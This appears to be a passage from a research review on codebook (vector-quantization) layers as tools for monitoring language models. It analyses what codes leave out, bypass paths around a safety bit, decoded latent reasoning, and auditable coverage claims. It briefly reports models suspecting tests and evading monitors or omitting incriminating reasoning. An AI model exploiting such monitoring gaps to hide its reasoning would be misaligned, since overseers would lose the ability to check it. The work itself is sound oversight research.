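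On automated interpretability, these built-in features scored 0.796, compared with 0.859 and 0.891 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder attached to ordinary models. The built-in features did better on feature absorption, a fault in which a general feature stays off because a more specific one activates instead. Absorption might also explain the gaps in the "search" feature. A feature's explanation can score well even when the feature misses cases, so features that are somewhat harder to explain but have fewer gaps may be better for monitoring.

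Mack and colleagues also point out a problem with the scores. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders attached to networks with random parameters scored almost as well as those attached to trained networks. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders with random features could match fully trained ones on automated interpretability and even on tests that edit the model's behaviour. A random network has learned nothing, so such scores must partly reflect regularities in the text. An audit of a language model's codebook would need to score an untrained network in the same way and count only the difference as evidence of what the trained model has learned.

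## Codebooks fitted to frozen models

An attached codebook leaves the language model unchanged. A researcher runs the finished model on some text, saves the hidden states from one layer, and trains three small components on them. An encoder maps each state into the space of the codes, a codebook replaces the result with the nearest code, and a decoder approximately reconstructs the original state from that code.

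Fitting a codebook to a frozen model avoids the retraining that a built-in codebook requires, and it takes little time and memory. Yu and colleagues fitted 400 codes to 500,000 hidden states from a model with three billion parameters in about nine minutes, using 2.5 gigabytes of memory. Hierarchical clustering, which groups states by comparing every pair, needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 states and failed on larger sets. A developer could therefore fit codebooks to many layers of every new model. However, the model still uses everything the codes leave out.

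### The quantization residual

If h is a hidden state and ĥ is the version that the decoder rebuilds from its code, the quantization residual is

r = h − ĥ.

The log determines only ĥ, but the model runs on h = ĥ + r. The three-code example from the first section shows what the log can miss. That example has no encoder or decoder, so ĥ is the code.

| Hidden state | Code | Rebuilt state | Residual |
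|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | (4, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| (3, 2) | 1 | (4, 0) | (−1, 2) |
| (3, −1) | 1 | (4, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Suppose a neuron in a later layer activates only when the second number exceeds 1.5. It responds to (3, 2) but not to (3, 1) or (3, −1), yet the log shows code 1 for all three. Logging the length of the residual would distinguish (3, 2) from the other two, since the length is 2.2 for (3, 2) and 1.4 for the others. But it would not help with a neuron that responds to the sign of the second number, because (3, 1) and (3, −1) have residuals of the same length.

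In a real model, the residual can hold far more information than the code. One of 400 codes carries at most 8.6 bits, while a hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision. The model may never use much of that detail, so the count doesn't show whether the residual matters. A direct test is to run the model on ĥ instead of h and see what changes. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) applies this test to sparse autoencoders, recording how much the prediction loss rises and how far the next-token probabilities move.

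Neither Garg and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report such a test for their codebooks. The nearest evidence is from the TokFSM experiment, where a frozen network made far fewer valid transitions when it ran on codes fitted to its activations. In that small network, the residual therefore contained much of the information needed for valid transitions.

Researchers know more about what sparse autoencoders leave out than about what codebooks leave out. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a hidden state as a weighted sum of learned directions, and it also leaves a residual, the part of the state that the sum misses. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and Smith (2024) found that a linear formula could predict about half of this residual from the original hidden state. When they ran the model on the rebuilt states, both halves contributed their share of the drop in performance.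 A codebook that allows one code per state probably leaves out more, since it has no weights and cannot combine directions.

The contents of the residual depend partly on the text used for fitting. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general sparse autoencoders for the model Gemma-2-9b with ones trained only on clinical text. On clinical text, the specialised ones left smaller errors, which contained fewer simple patterns. Codebooks fitted to film reviews or news stories may similarly leave out much of what a model represents when it writes code or plans a task.

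Rare features are especially likely to end up in the residual. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with known features, some much more common than others. The best type of sparse autoencoder recovered 43% of the features, and three other types recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, even though reconstruction was good. Training codebooks to reduce average error also favors common states over rare ones.

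### CLVQ-VAE: codes between two layers

Garg and colleagues fitted their system, CLVQ-VAE, to four language models on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, whether a comment is toxic, and which of four topics a news story covers. They first trained two small older models, RoBERTa and BERT, further on each task, but only prompted two general models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. The codebook encodes the states of one layer, and the decoder predicts the states four layers higher. The residual therefore mixes information the codes dropped with anything the decoder failed to learn about the layers in between.

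Adding codes brought quickly diminishing returns. For RoBERTa on film reviews, the researchers measured perplexity, the effective number of codes in use, and divided it by the size of the codebook. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity gives the average information in one log entry:

| Codes | Perplexity | Perplexity as a share of codebook size | Bits per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 4.9 |
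| 100 | 50 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 400 | 139 | 35% | 7.1 |
| 800 | 168 | 21% | 7.4 |
| 1,200 | 185 | 15% | 7.5 |

Tripling the codebook from 400 to 1,200 codes added only 0.4 bits per entry. Garg and colleagues chose 400 because several concepts have to share a code in smaller codebooks. Larger ones may split a concept across codes and leave many entries barely used. Elsewhere they report a perplexity of about 210 for 400 codes on the same model and task, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values.

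Code use also depended heavily on the encoder's setup. The encoder blends the original hidden state with a transformed copy. Under four of the rules tested for setting the proportions, the best validation loss was almost identical, at 0.032 or 0.033, while the final codebook perplexity ranged from 40 to 211. Because the language model was the same every time, a monitor can't treat the number of codes in use as a property of the model.

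A likely reason the loss barely changed is that the decoder also receives the encoder's unquantized outputs through a bypass connection. Garg and colleagues argue that the bypass can carry low-level detail, leaving the codes free to represent distinct concepts. In an appendix, they compared versions with and without the bypass in nine combinations of model and task. The codes were less similar to one another with the bypass in eight of the nine. Without it, the average cosine similarity between codes reached 0.98 in one case, which means that nearly all of them pointed in almost the same direction.

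The codes became more distinct when the bypass relieved them of having to carry all the information. This supports the bypass as an aid to interpretation but is discouraging for coverage. The comparison also omits how well each version predicted the higher layer, which would show how much the codes can reconstruct on their own.

### What removing a code's direction can show

To test whether the codes matter, Garg and colleagues found the word that contributed most to the model's prediction and looked up its code c. They then removed the direction of c from a vector x representing the whole sentence:

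x′ = x − ((x · c) / |c|²) c.

In the two-number example, removing the direction of code 1 from (3, 2) leaves (0, 2). A separate small classifier, trained on the original sentence vectors, then predicted the label from x′. The table shows how much its accuracy fell, as a percentage of its original accuracy.

| Model | Film reviews | Toxic comments | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 93.2% | 32.8% | 86.4% |
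| BERT | 35.6% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.0% | 30.1% | 15.1% |

The largest drop was for RoBERTa on film reviews, where accuracy fell from 0.878 to 0.059. Guessing between the two labels would score about 0.5, and reversing the classifier's answers would make 94% of them correct. The vector therefore still contained the information about the review, but removing the direction had caused the classifier to usually choose the wrong label.

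Removing codes that belonged to other words also lowered accuracy, to 0.62 in the same setting, while removing a random direction lowered it only to 0.82. Removing the chosen code lowered accuracy more than removing other codes in eight of nine settings, so the effect is partly specific to that code, but part of it comes from removing any code at all.

The smallest drop is more informative about coverage. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on news topics fell only from 0.890 to 0.876, so nearly all the information the classifier needed lay outside the direction of the code. The codes of other words may record some of that information, since the sentence vector averages all the tokens, but this test can't show whether they do.

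*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks the kinds of evidence for a claim about a feature. A successful classifier trained on hidden states ranks near the bottom, and stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring what the model then does. Garg and colleagues changed a vector but measured the output of a separate classifier, not the language model's, so their test is better evidence of what the vector contains than of what the model uses.

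In a test of whether people could use the codes, 14 annotators guessed whether the model had called each of 19 film reviews positive or negative. Instead of the review, they saw a word cloud of the tokens that shared a code with its most important word. They were right 78% of the time, compared with 54% for word clouds from hierarchical clustering. The model had misjudged about half of the reviews, so annotators could not succeed just by identifying the true sentiment.

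However, the annotators mostly agreed with one another, so their 266 answers amount to little more than 19 independent cases. A rate of 78% corresponds to about 15 of those, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to about 90%. The task also had only two possible answers, and the researchers had already picked out the word that mattered. A monitor reading a full log would have to find that word first.

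### VQLC: codes for a single layer

VQLC, by Yu and colleagues, is a cleaner example of the design. Its decoder receives only the code and rebuilds the same layer that the encoder read. After training, the researchers represent each concept by the average of all the encoded states assigned to its code, because the code itself still reflects earlier stages of training.

VQLC also has a promising way to recover dead codes. If a code receives no states for 100 training steps, VQLC moves it to one of the states in the current batch that lie farthest from their assigned codes. The resets discussed in the section on training instead move dead codes to an average of recent states, which favours common ones. VQLC's method should give rare states a better chance of getting their own code, although it could also waste codes on outliers.

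The researchers tested recovery on RoBERTa with news stories by removing a code's direction and measuring how the prediction changed. With recovery, the model's confidence changed by 0.729 on average and 87.9% of predictions changed, compared with 0.714 and 83.4% without recovery. The benefit is small, and the comparison doesn't report code use, so it can't show how many codes recovery saved or whether they represented rare states.

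In the comparison with sparse autoencoders, 397 to 399 of the 400 codes were assigned to at least one token in the training data. The "active rate" on test data was lower, at 74% to 89%. Every token receives a code, so this rate is presumably the share of codes that appeared at least once. If so, 11% to 26% of the codes never appeared in new text from the same source, but a monitor could not safely delete them because nearly all the codes appeared in the training data.

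VQLC's codes were about as influential as the groups found by ordinary clustering. Across four models and three tasks, removing VQLC's direction changed confidence the most in seven of twelve cases, often by a narrow margin. For RoBERTa on news, the change was 0.726 for VQLC, 0.722 for hierarchical clustering and 0.718 for k-means. VQLC's advantage was clearer on general models, but the effects there were smaller. For Llama-2-7B, removing VQLC's direction changed confidence by 0.03 to 0.12, depending on the task.

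A larger change also doesn't always mean a better code, because vectors that contain a lot of the state score higher on this test whether or not they represent one clear concept. If every state had its own code, for example, the direction to remove would be the state itself, and removing it would leave the model with nothing.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

This problem affects the comparison that Yu and colleagues made with existing sparse autoencoders for two newer models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B. In one version, they assigned each token to its strongest feature, averaged the hidden states of all tokens with the same feature, and removed the direction of that average. In another, they switched off the five strongest features directly and ran the model on the rebuilt state. The figures are changes in confidence:

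| Model and task | VQLC | Average for the strongest feature | Five features switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news topics | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.207 |
| Qwen, toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.327 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Gemma, news topics | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
| Gemma, toxic comments | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Gemma, film reviews | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.013 |

VQLC did better than the single-feature version of the sparse autoencoder every time, but that version discards most of the autoencoder's description, which depends on combining features. When the researchers switched off five features together, the sparse autoencoder had the larger effect in two of six cases. VQLC also had an advantage because the researchers fitted its codes to text from each task, while the sparse autoencoders were general-purpose. They treat the two methods as complementary rather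 than competing, which seems right.

For a monitor, choosing between the two tools means trading vocabulary size against residual size. On Qwen with news stories, VQLC needed 399 concepts. Sorting tokens by their strongest feature produced 1,834 groups, and sorting them by their five strongest produced 176,251. Reviewers could realistically read 399 codes but not 176,251 combinations, though the combinations distinguish many states that a single code merges.

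### Eight codes for a video model

A codebook can pass every statistical test its makers set and still omit almost everything of interest. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) studies V-JEPA 2, a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. The model predicts these parts as internal vectors rather than pixels, so it has no built-in way to display what it has learned. Liu attached an eight-code codebook to the frozen model and fitted the codebook to 48 short videos of five activities. Each video produced 1,568 vectors.

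Five of the eight codes were in use, with a perplexity of 4.6, which Liu considers healthy. Two other combinations of training settings led to codebook collapse. When Liu averaged the vectors across each frame before quantizing them, code use also fell sharply, and one of the three comparisons between activities was no longer significant.

The setup has no decoder, so nothing in training requires the codes to preserve the model's states. A layer reduces each vector from 1,024 numbers to 256 and is trained only to bring the result close to a code. It can do this by discarding differences between states, even though those differences are still available to the video model. The distance to the nearest code fell almost to zero within 200 steps, but this does not show that the codes left out little of the model's state.

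To compare activities, Liu took the most common code in each video:

| Activity | Code 5 | Code 4 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery | about 100% | – | – |
| High jump | about 100% | – | – |
| Bowling | about 90% | about 10% | – |
| Kite flying | about 90% | about 10% | – |
| Marching | about 70% | about 20% | about 10% |

Code 5 is the most common code for every activity. Liu measures the association between codes and activities with mutual information, which is how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the activity. The published values are 0.036 bits for both archery against bowling and kite flying against high jump, and 0.117 bits for marching against archery. The stated maximum is 3 bits.

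The published values and the maximum both need correcting. Eight codes can carry 3 bits, but a choice between two equally likely activities contains only 1 bit, so the relevant maximum is 1 bit. The percentages in the table give about 0.05 and 0.17 bits, and the published values match these quantities in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. After both corrections, the codes provide 5% to 17% of the information needed to tell two activities apart. Someone who saw only a video's most common code and guessed as well as possible would be right 55% of the time for archery against bowling and 65% for marching against archery.

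### Why a significant association is weak evidence of coverage

Liu reports that all three associations are highly significant, with p-values of about 0.0001 or less. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no association at all, and it depends on the amount of data as well as on the strength of the association. The usual chi-squared statistic is roughly

χ² ≈ 2 × N × I,

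where N is the number of independent observations and I is the mutual information in nats. With I = 0.036, 20 observations give about 1.4, well below the 3.8 needed for significance at the 5% level with two codes. With 2,000 observations, the statistic is 144. Even an association too weak to be useful becomes significant with enough data.

Liu acknowledges that the tests count vectors from the same video as independent observations, and that the real sample size is closer to nine or ten videos per activity. At that size, 10% is a single video. One bowling video out of ten with a different code is no evidence that bowling differs from archery, and even three out of ten for marching could easily be chance.

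A larger sample would solve the statistical problem but not the problem of coverage. Let B be the behaviour a monitor cares about, h the hidden state and c its code. Because the state determines the code, the information splits exactly into two parts:

I(B; h) = I(B; c) + I(B; h | c).

The first term on the right is the information the code gives about the behaviour. The second is the information the full state would add for someone who already knew the code. Tests of association show that the first term is greater than zero, but separation coverage requires the second to be close to zero.

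Suppose the states (3, 1) and (3, 2) are equally common and lead to different behaviour. The state then carries 1 bit about the behaviour. Both states have code 1, so the code carries none of that bit and all of it is in the second part. The video model is probably close to this case. It recognises actions well, so its states presumably distinguish archery from bowling almost perfectly. If so, a video's most common code is missing about 0.95 of the 1 bit, although the full sequence of 1,568 codes may carry some of what is missing.

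Likewise, the label purity that Garg and colleagues measured shows only what the codes reveal about the labels. To learn what the codes miss, researchers would have to take tokens with the same code and check whether their original hidden states still predict the label. They would also need to repeat this for every behaviour that matters, because a code that separates positive from negative reviews may merge states that differ in some other way.

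### Training the codes to mark one behaviour

A developer who knows which distinction matters can train the codes to preserve it. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, did this to find the attention heads most closely linked to a behaviour such as truthfulness. For each head, they split the encoded activation into eight pieces and replaced each piece with one of 32 codes. The training objective was to rebuild the activation while also pulling together examples with the same label, such as truthful answers, and pushing apart examples with different labels.

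They then scored each head by how well its codes distinguished truthful from untruthful answers held out of training, and steered the model by adding a vector to the activations of the best heads. An AI judge rated 78% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers truthful with this steering, compared with 33% without it. The headline result, an 81.5% increase in a truthfulness score on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is weaker because it is measured against an earlier steering method. That method scored 24.5 and the new one 44.4, but the model scored 40.2 without steering, so most of the gain came from avoiding the harm the earlier method did.

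Training with labels did not make every head informative. After quantization, truthful and untruthful answers became clearly separate in the best head but remained mixed in the worst. Training can therefore help codes preserve a distinction but can't add one that the activations lack.

This approach loses much of the appeal of codebooks for oversight because it needs labelled examples of the behaviour. Like a linear probe, it therefore depends on someone knowing in advance what to look for. Codes trained to separate truthful answers from false ones may still fail to distinguish states in which the model suspects it is being tested from states in which it doesn't.

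## Discrete bottlenecks proposed for safety and for readable reasoning

Zhan and colleagues trained codes to mark a labelled behaviour, but those codes sat beside a frozen model. A developer can also put a labelled code inside the running model, so that an overseer can read the model's classification and override it. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) did this with a single bit that stands for "safe" or "unsafe". In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a far larger set of codes to reason in and a decoder that turns the codes back into text.

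### A safety bit halfway through the model

Feng and colleagues inserted a module halfway through the layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The module's encoder reads the hidden states of the whole prompt and computes a few numbers for each position. The sign of the first number sets the safety bit s, where 1 means "safe, so help" and 0 means "unsafe, so refuse". The other numbers correspond to further bits, called u, which have no assigned meaning. Feng and colleagues describe u as capturing the semantic information the model needs to write its answer.

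The module turns s and u into a vector r and passes it on by cross-attention, in which one set of vectors looks things up in another:

Q = hW_Q, K = rW_K, V = rW_V.

The keys K and values V come from the code, but the queries Q come from h, the lower layers' ordinary hidden state, which is continuous and does not appear in the code.

```
prompt → lower layers → h → cross-attention → upper layers → answer
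                                   ↑
          safety bit s (from the prompt) and bits u (random)
```

When the model answers a prompt, it draws the bits of u at random for every position before it starts writing, instead of using the encoder's numbers for u. It copies one value of s to all positions. The code therefore holds at most one bit of information about the prompt, however long the prompt is.

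The training procedure never gave u anything to carry. In the first stage, the loss rewards the encoder for getting s right and penalises each bit of u by

log 2 − (entropy of the bit),

which is zero for a fair coin and 0.37 for a bit that comes out as 1 nine times in ten. Nothing in the loss pushes the other way, so the encoder does best by making u pure noise. The second stage, which teaches the upper layers to use the code, draws u at random as well.

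Feng and colleagues tested u by fixing s at 1 and generating answers with ten different draws of u. A request for tips on staying healthy produced nine different answers, but "What is the capital of France?" produced the same answer every time. They conclude that u affects style and wording rather than facts. But s and u contain nothing about France, so that information must have reached the upper layers through h. The published equations show h only as the source of the queries, though blocks of this kind normally also add h to their output, and this one presumably does too. Whether or not it does, h is a bypass, so the model lacks path coverage.

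A log of s and u would thus contain one informative bit and a list of random numbers. The random numbers are needed to reproduce an answer exactly, but a monitor can't learn anything from them about what the model is doing. To remove the bypass, the developers would have to make u carry all the information about the prompt that the upper layers need, which is much harder to design.

### Does the bit hold the whole safety decision?

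The bit could still control refusals completely, even if the rest of the answer bypasses it. Feng and colleagues tested this on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", are written to resemble unsafe ones.

| Safety bit | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Always 0 ("unsafe") | 0% | 100% |
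| Always 1 ("safe") | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Set by the encoder | 32.8% | 99.5% |

Setting the bit to 0 always produces a refusal, so the upper layers do respond to it. But the bit does not hold the whole decision. When it is set to 1, the model still refuses 39% of unsafe prompts but fails to help with only 4.8% of safe ones. Since the bit is the same for both groups, the model must be using information from the bypass to distinguish them.

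This second safety mechanism almost certainly comes from the original model. In the second stage of training, the researchers used harmless instructions, each paired with a helpful answer for s = 1 and one of twelve stock refusals for s = 0. No example trained the upper layers to answer an unsafe prompt when s = 1, so the original model's refusal behavior survived.

Overriding the bit leaves the model's earlier safety training in place, which Feng and colleagues rightly count as a strength for safety. But it also means that a monitor reading only the code would miss part of the model's safety judgement. The steering tests on Tamkin and colleagues' topic codes left a similar gap.

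When the encoder controlled the bit, the model refused 199 of the 200 unsafe prompts, but it also refused 168 of the 250 safe ones. The encoder had separated safe from unsafe almost perfectly on held-out prompts from its training sources. However, all of its safe training prompts came from one dataset and all of its unsafe ones from another, so it may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart. Feng and colleagues say that it reacts to surface patterns such as the word "kill". On three other collections of harmful questions, the model gave harmful answers to an average of about 2%, compared with 24% for the original model, although the results were weaker on some inputs unlike the training data.

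Another limit is that the encoder sets the bit from the prompt alone, and the bit stays the same until the answer ends. Better training data would not fix this. If an agent received a harmless task and took a harmful step halfway through, the log would show "safe" throughout.

Adding the module made the model less capable, especially at mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 36.1% to 24.0%, while scores on three other benchmarks fell by 1.3 to 4.5 percentage points. Feng and colleagues blame the lack of mathematics in the training data and suggest that the bottleneck may remove reasoning steps. But their comparison model, trained on the same helpful answers without the module, scored 33.6% on GSM8K, so the data probably explains only a small part of the loss. The second explanation is also doubtful, because the reasoning does not pass through the code.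 A likelier cause is that the module disturbs the hidden states, perhaps by adding random bits at every position, but nobody has tested this.

### Reasoning in codes instead of words

The one informative bit in Safe Transformer has a clear meaning but very little content. The codes in Chang and colleagues' Discrete Latent Reasoning carry much of a model's reasoning, but a reader needs a decoder to find out what they mean.

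Written reasoning is slow and expensive to produce. In latent reasoning, a model works through the intermediate steps in internal vectors instead of words, so the process is shorter but unreadable. Chang and colleagues replace those vectors with codes. They built the codebook from about a million written solutions to mathematics problems, in four steps:

1. They turned each solution into a square picture of its text, up to 1,024 pixels wide.
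2. An encoder from DeepSeek-OCR2, a system for reading text in images, compressed the picture into at most 256 vectors. A solution of 2,048 tokens, the longest they allowed, therefore shrinks about eightfold.
3. They added a little noise to each vector and replaced it with the nearest of 10,000 codes. The codes started at the centres of clusters in the data, to prevent early collapse, and the noise was meant to bring more of them into use.
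4. They trained a decoder to write out the original text from the codes. At first it also practised on the unquantized vectors, but they phased these out during the first pass through the data.

They then added the 10,000 codes to a language model's vocabulary, treating each code as a new word. The model learned to read a problem, write a short sequence of codes and then give the answer in ordinary text.

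This design has the path coverage that Safe Transformer lacks. The model reads its own codes back in as tokens, and no other vector passes from one step to the next, so anyone with the model, the problem and the codes can recompute everything that led to the answer. However, the model can also attend to the problem at every step, so the codes don't have to contain all of its reasoning.

The results suggest that the model puts a good deal of its reasoning into the codes. Qwen3-VL-4B, a model from Alibaba, solved 26.2% of GSM8K problems when it had to answer at once, 63.3% when it reasoned in codes and 81.2% when it reasoned in words. Cutting the codes off after four steps lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks by 12.4 percentage points.

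### How well the decoder recovers the reasoning

Chang and colleagues publish six decoded examples. In five of them the arithmetic is right, but details change. Eliza becomes Ethan, metres become miles, and 45 slices of pizza become "45 people at the party". They do not publish a score for how accurately the decoder recovers text, or report how many of the 10,000 codes the model uses.

The sixth example is more troubling. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and yields 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each, and the question is when it starts to make money. The decoded text multiplies the price of the tree by the price of a lemon to get a meaningless $135, yet the model still gives the correct answer, one year. Chang and colleagues describe the error as noise in the numbers and maintain that the codes preserve the core logic on every benchmark, but here the decoded logic is wrong too.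 A monitor reading the decoded text could not tell whether the codes held sound reasoning that the decoder misread, or held very little while the model got the answer straight from the problem.

Chang and colleagues consider the changed names and units inconsequential. That is fair for school arithmetic, where swapping Tom and Sarah doesn't change the answer. But if an agent is planning to send someone a confidential file, the recipient's name may be the only detail that shows whether the action is permitted or a leak.

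The decoder is also a language model, so it can write a plausible sentence whether or not the codes support it. Swapping one code for another and checking whether the decoded text and the answer change together would help show whether the codes support the text. Tamkin and colleagues ran this kind of test on their artificial state machine, but Chang and colleagues report no similar test.

### What the compression may drop

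The table compares reasoning in words with reasoning in codes for Qwen3-VL-4B, using average lengths:

| Problems | Tokens in words | Accuracy | Codes | Accuracy | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 127.3 | 81.2% | 6.5 | 63.3% | 20 times |
| GSM-Hard | 191.1 | 53.4% | 7.0 | 18.3% | 27 times |
| SVAMP | 55.9 | 84.3% | 3.8 | 72.7% | 15 times |
| MultiArith | 59.1 | 98.3% | 4.3 | 98.3% | 14 times |
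| MATH-500 | 291.5 | 55.8% | 28.4 | 44.6% | 10 times |

Reasoning in codes is as accurate as reasoning in words on MultiArith, whose problems are easy, and does worst on GSM-Hard, which consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers. The steps are the same in GSM8K and GSM-Hard, so the larger numbers must cause the difficulty. Specifying a number like 2,256,855 takes 21 bits and a single code holds at most 14, yet the model uses hardly more codes on GSM-Hard than on GSM8K. From GSM8K to GSM-Hard, accuracy fell by 71% with codes and by about a third with words. Exact large numbers are probably among the first things the codes lose.

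The researchers could also choose how much to compress. When they halved the font size in the pictures, the average solution shrank from 5.2 codes to 2.8, and average accuracy on the four school-level benchmarks fell from 57.3% to 51.7%. These figures are from before the last stage of training.

For oversight, the more serious losses may be of content that doesn't affect the answer. A model's written reasoning can include doubts, abandoned plans and remarks about being tested. Chang and colleagues removed the introductory prose from the worked solutions they used to train their codebook, so the decoder has probably seen almost no such remarks. If a model in this system suspected a test, the codes might not represent that suspicion, and the decoder might translate it into a line of arithmetic.

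In the last stage of training, the decoder translates the model's codes into text, and a second language model reads the problem and the translation. The first model earns a reward if the second one gets the right answer. This encourages codes whose translation is useful, but because the second model also sees the problem, it can sometimes solve it even when the translation is worthless. Without this reward, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.3% to 59.6%, so the reward helps the model solve problems. The researchers did not measure whether it makes the codes more readable.

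### Comparison with continuous reasoning

A model that reasons in continuous vectors can also have a decoder. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether such a decoder helps a monitor. They gave small models questions with a hint that contained the correct answer, and trained monitors to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. A score of 0.5 is again equivalent to guessing.

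For the model that came with its own trained decoder, a monitor given only the final answer scored about 0.81 on mathematics. Adding the decoder's text raised this only to 0.83. A monitor using a cruder translation, which lists the words each vector most resembles, reached 0.89, and a probe on the hidden states at the answer reached 0.90. On general questions, the decoder's output collapsed into a single uninformative pattern.

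Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitoring depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words or vectors. Their evidence comes from one billion-parameter model that they had trained to rely on hints, so it may not carry over to large models. For the model with the decoder, the probe was also unreliable on unfamiliar general questions, where it scored only 0.53.

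Their results also suggest a problem with monitoring Chang and colleagues' codes. When a model that reasoned in words took its answer to a mathematics problem from the hint, the answer contradicted its last written step 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. Such contradictions are therefore a useful warning sign. But the lemon-tree example contains one even though there was no hint, so the decoder's mistakes could cause false alarms in a monitor that reads decoded codes.

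*Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models that reason in new tokens with no assigned meaning, and one published sample repeats the same token dozens of times in a row. A solution of 28 codes in Chang and colleagues' system would have about 28 times the opaque depth of a single pass through the model under Sheffield and colleagues' conditions for readable steps. Sheffield and colleagues also discuss an alternative definition that would treat abstract tokens like ordinary words, which would reduce the opaque depth to about that of a single pass.

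*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports a similar gap for a Google model that refines a whole passage of text over many steps and passes continuous information between them. The model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary model if the intermediate states are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. The measure therefore depends almost entirely on evidence that the states can be read. For Chang and colleagues' codes, that evidence consists mainly of the six examples.

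### No sign of codebook layers in deployed models

No developer appears to have reported a deployed language model that uses codebook layers for oversight. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that none exists, because companies publish little about their architectures. The systems in this section are research models with at most 8 billion parameters.

The oversight tools that developers have described analyze text or continuous hidden states. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring of the model's actions and written reasoning. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also uses classifiers on the model's activations to detect cyber abuse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes probes for emotions and measurements of whether the model suspects it is being tested without saying so.

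OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. The company says this makes it important to develop ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

But the best-documented recent change in architecture moves away from discrete codes. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* that part of Astra runs its hidden states through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. OpenAI says it has limited this looping to keep the reasoning legible. Studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, whereas the codebooks tested so far have usually made language models less accurate.

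## Which coverage claims an oversight tool could support

No developer is known to have deployed codebook layers for oversight, so none has yet had to state in writing what such a layer covers. A claim of "full coverage" would be too vague to check, but a customer or regulator could check the four narrower claims below, which are listed from best to least supported.

| Claim | Possible wording | Test | Main limit |
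|---|---|---|---|
| Path | "All information that moves between positions in the text passes through logged codes." | Replay outputs from the log and trace every connection. | It leaves open what the codes mean. |
| Use | "On dataset D, X% of activations fell on codes that a person has reviewed." | Count, then estimate how often unseen codes will appear. | It measures common behaviour, while dangerous behaviour may be rare. |
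| Separation | "On dataset D, states that shared a code led to the same behaviours from list L, within tolerance T." | Compare later outputs and exchange states that share a code. | It covers only the listed behaviours. |
| Meaning | "Our interpretation of each reviewed code predicts where it appears in new text and what happens when we switch it on or off." | Check predictions on new text and intervene on the codes. | Every code needs its own test. |

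### Path: replaying the log

The path claim suits a model with a codebook on every attention head, like the 24-layer language model of Tamkin and colleagues. An auditor can test the claim by replaying the log with a program that cannot access the earlier text or raw vectors. If the program reproduces the model's next-token probabilities, apart from rounding differences, the log contained enough information for that prediction.

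A second test checks directly for a bypass. The auditor takes two passages of the same length that end in the same token, runs the model on the second, and replaces all the codes at the passage's last position with those from the first. The model should now predict exactly what it predicted for the first passage. If it doesn't, some information about the second passage reached the output by another path.

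Both tests cover only the passages tried, so they can miss a bypass that a model uses only in rare circumstances. Tracing every connection in the design avoids this problem, but the running software can differ from the design, for example because of a bug. A replay can expose that difference, so the auditor needs both the trace and the replay.

A model that supports the path claim is slower as well as less accurate. Tamkin and colleagues found that their 410-million-parameter model generated 69% fewer tokens per second with codebooks than without them. With a faster search for the most similar codes, it generated about half as many as the original model. They expect further engineering to narrow the gap.

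### Use: how often an unseen code may appear

To support the use claim, a developer runs the model on a dataset and reports the share of activations that fell on reviewed codes. This share is exact for that dataset but harder to project onto future text, because codes that never appeared in the test may appear later.

Surgeons have the same problem with an operation that has had no complications so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them of the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in 1983. If an event has not happened in n cases, its true rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from a short calculation. If a code fires on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that it stays unseen in n independent tokens is

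(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn),

which falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3.

A code that never appeared in the 1,310,720 tokens of the TokFSM test could still fire about 2.3 times per million tokens, or 2,300 times in a billion.

Strictly, this limit applies to a code chosen before the test. If many codes fired at exactly this rate, about 5% of them would go unseen by chance. A limit that holds for all 200,000 codes in the model at once requires replacing ln 20 with ln (20 × 200,000), or 15.2, which raises the limit for any one unseen code to 11.6 firings per million tokens.

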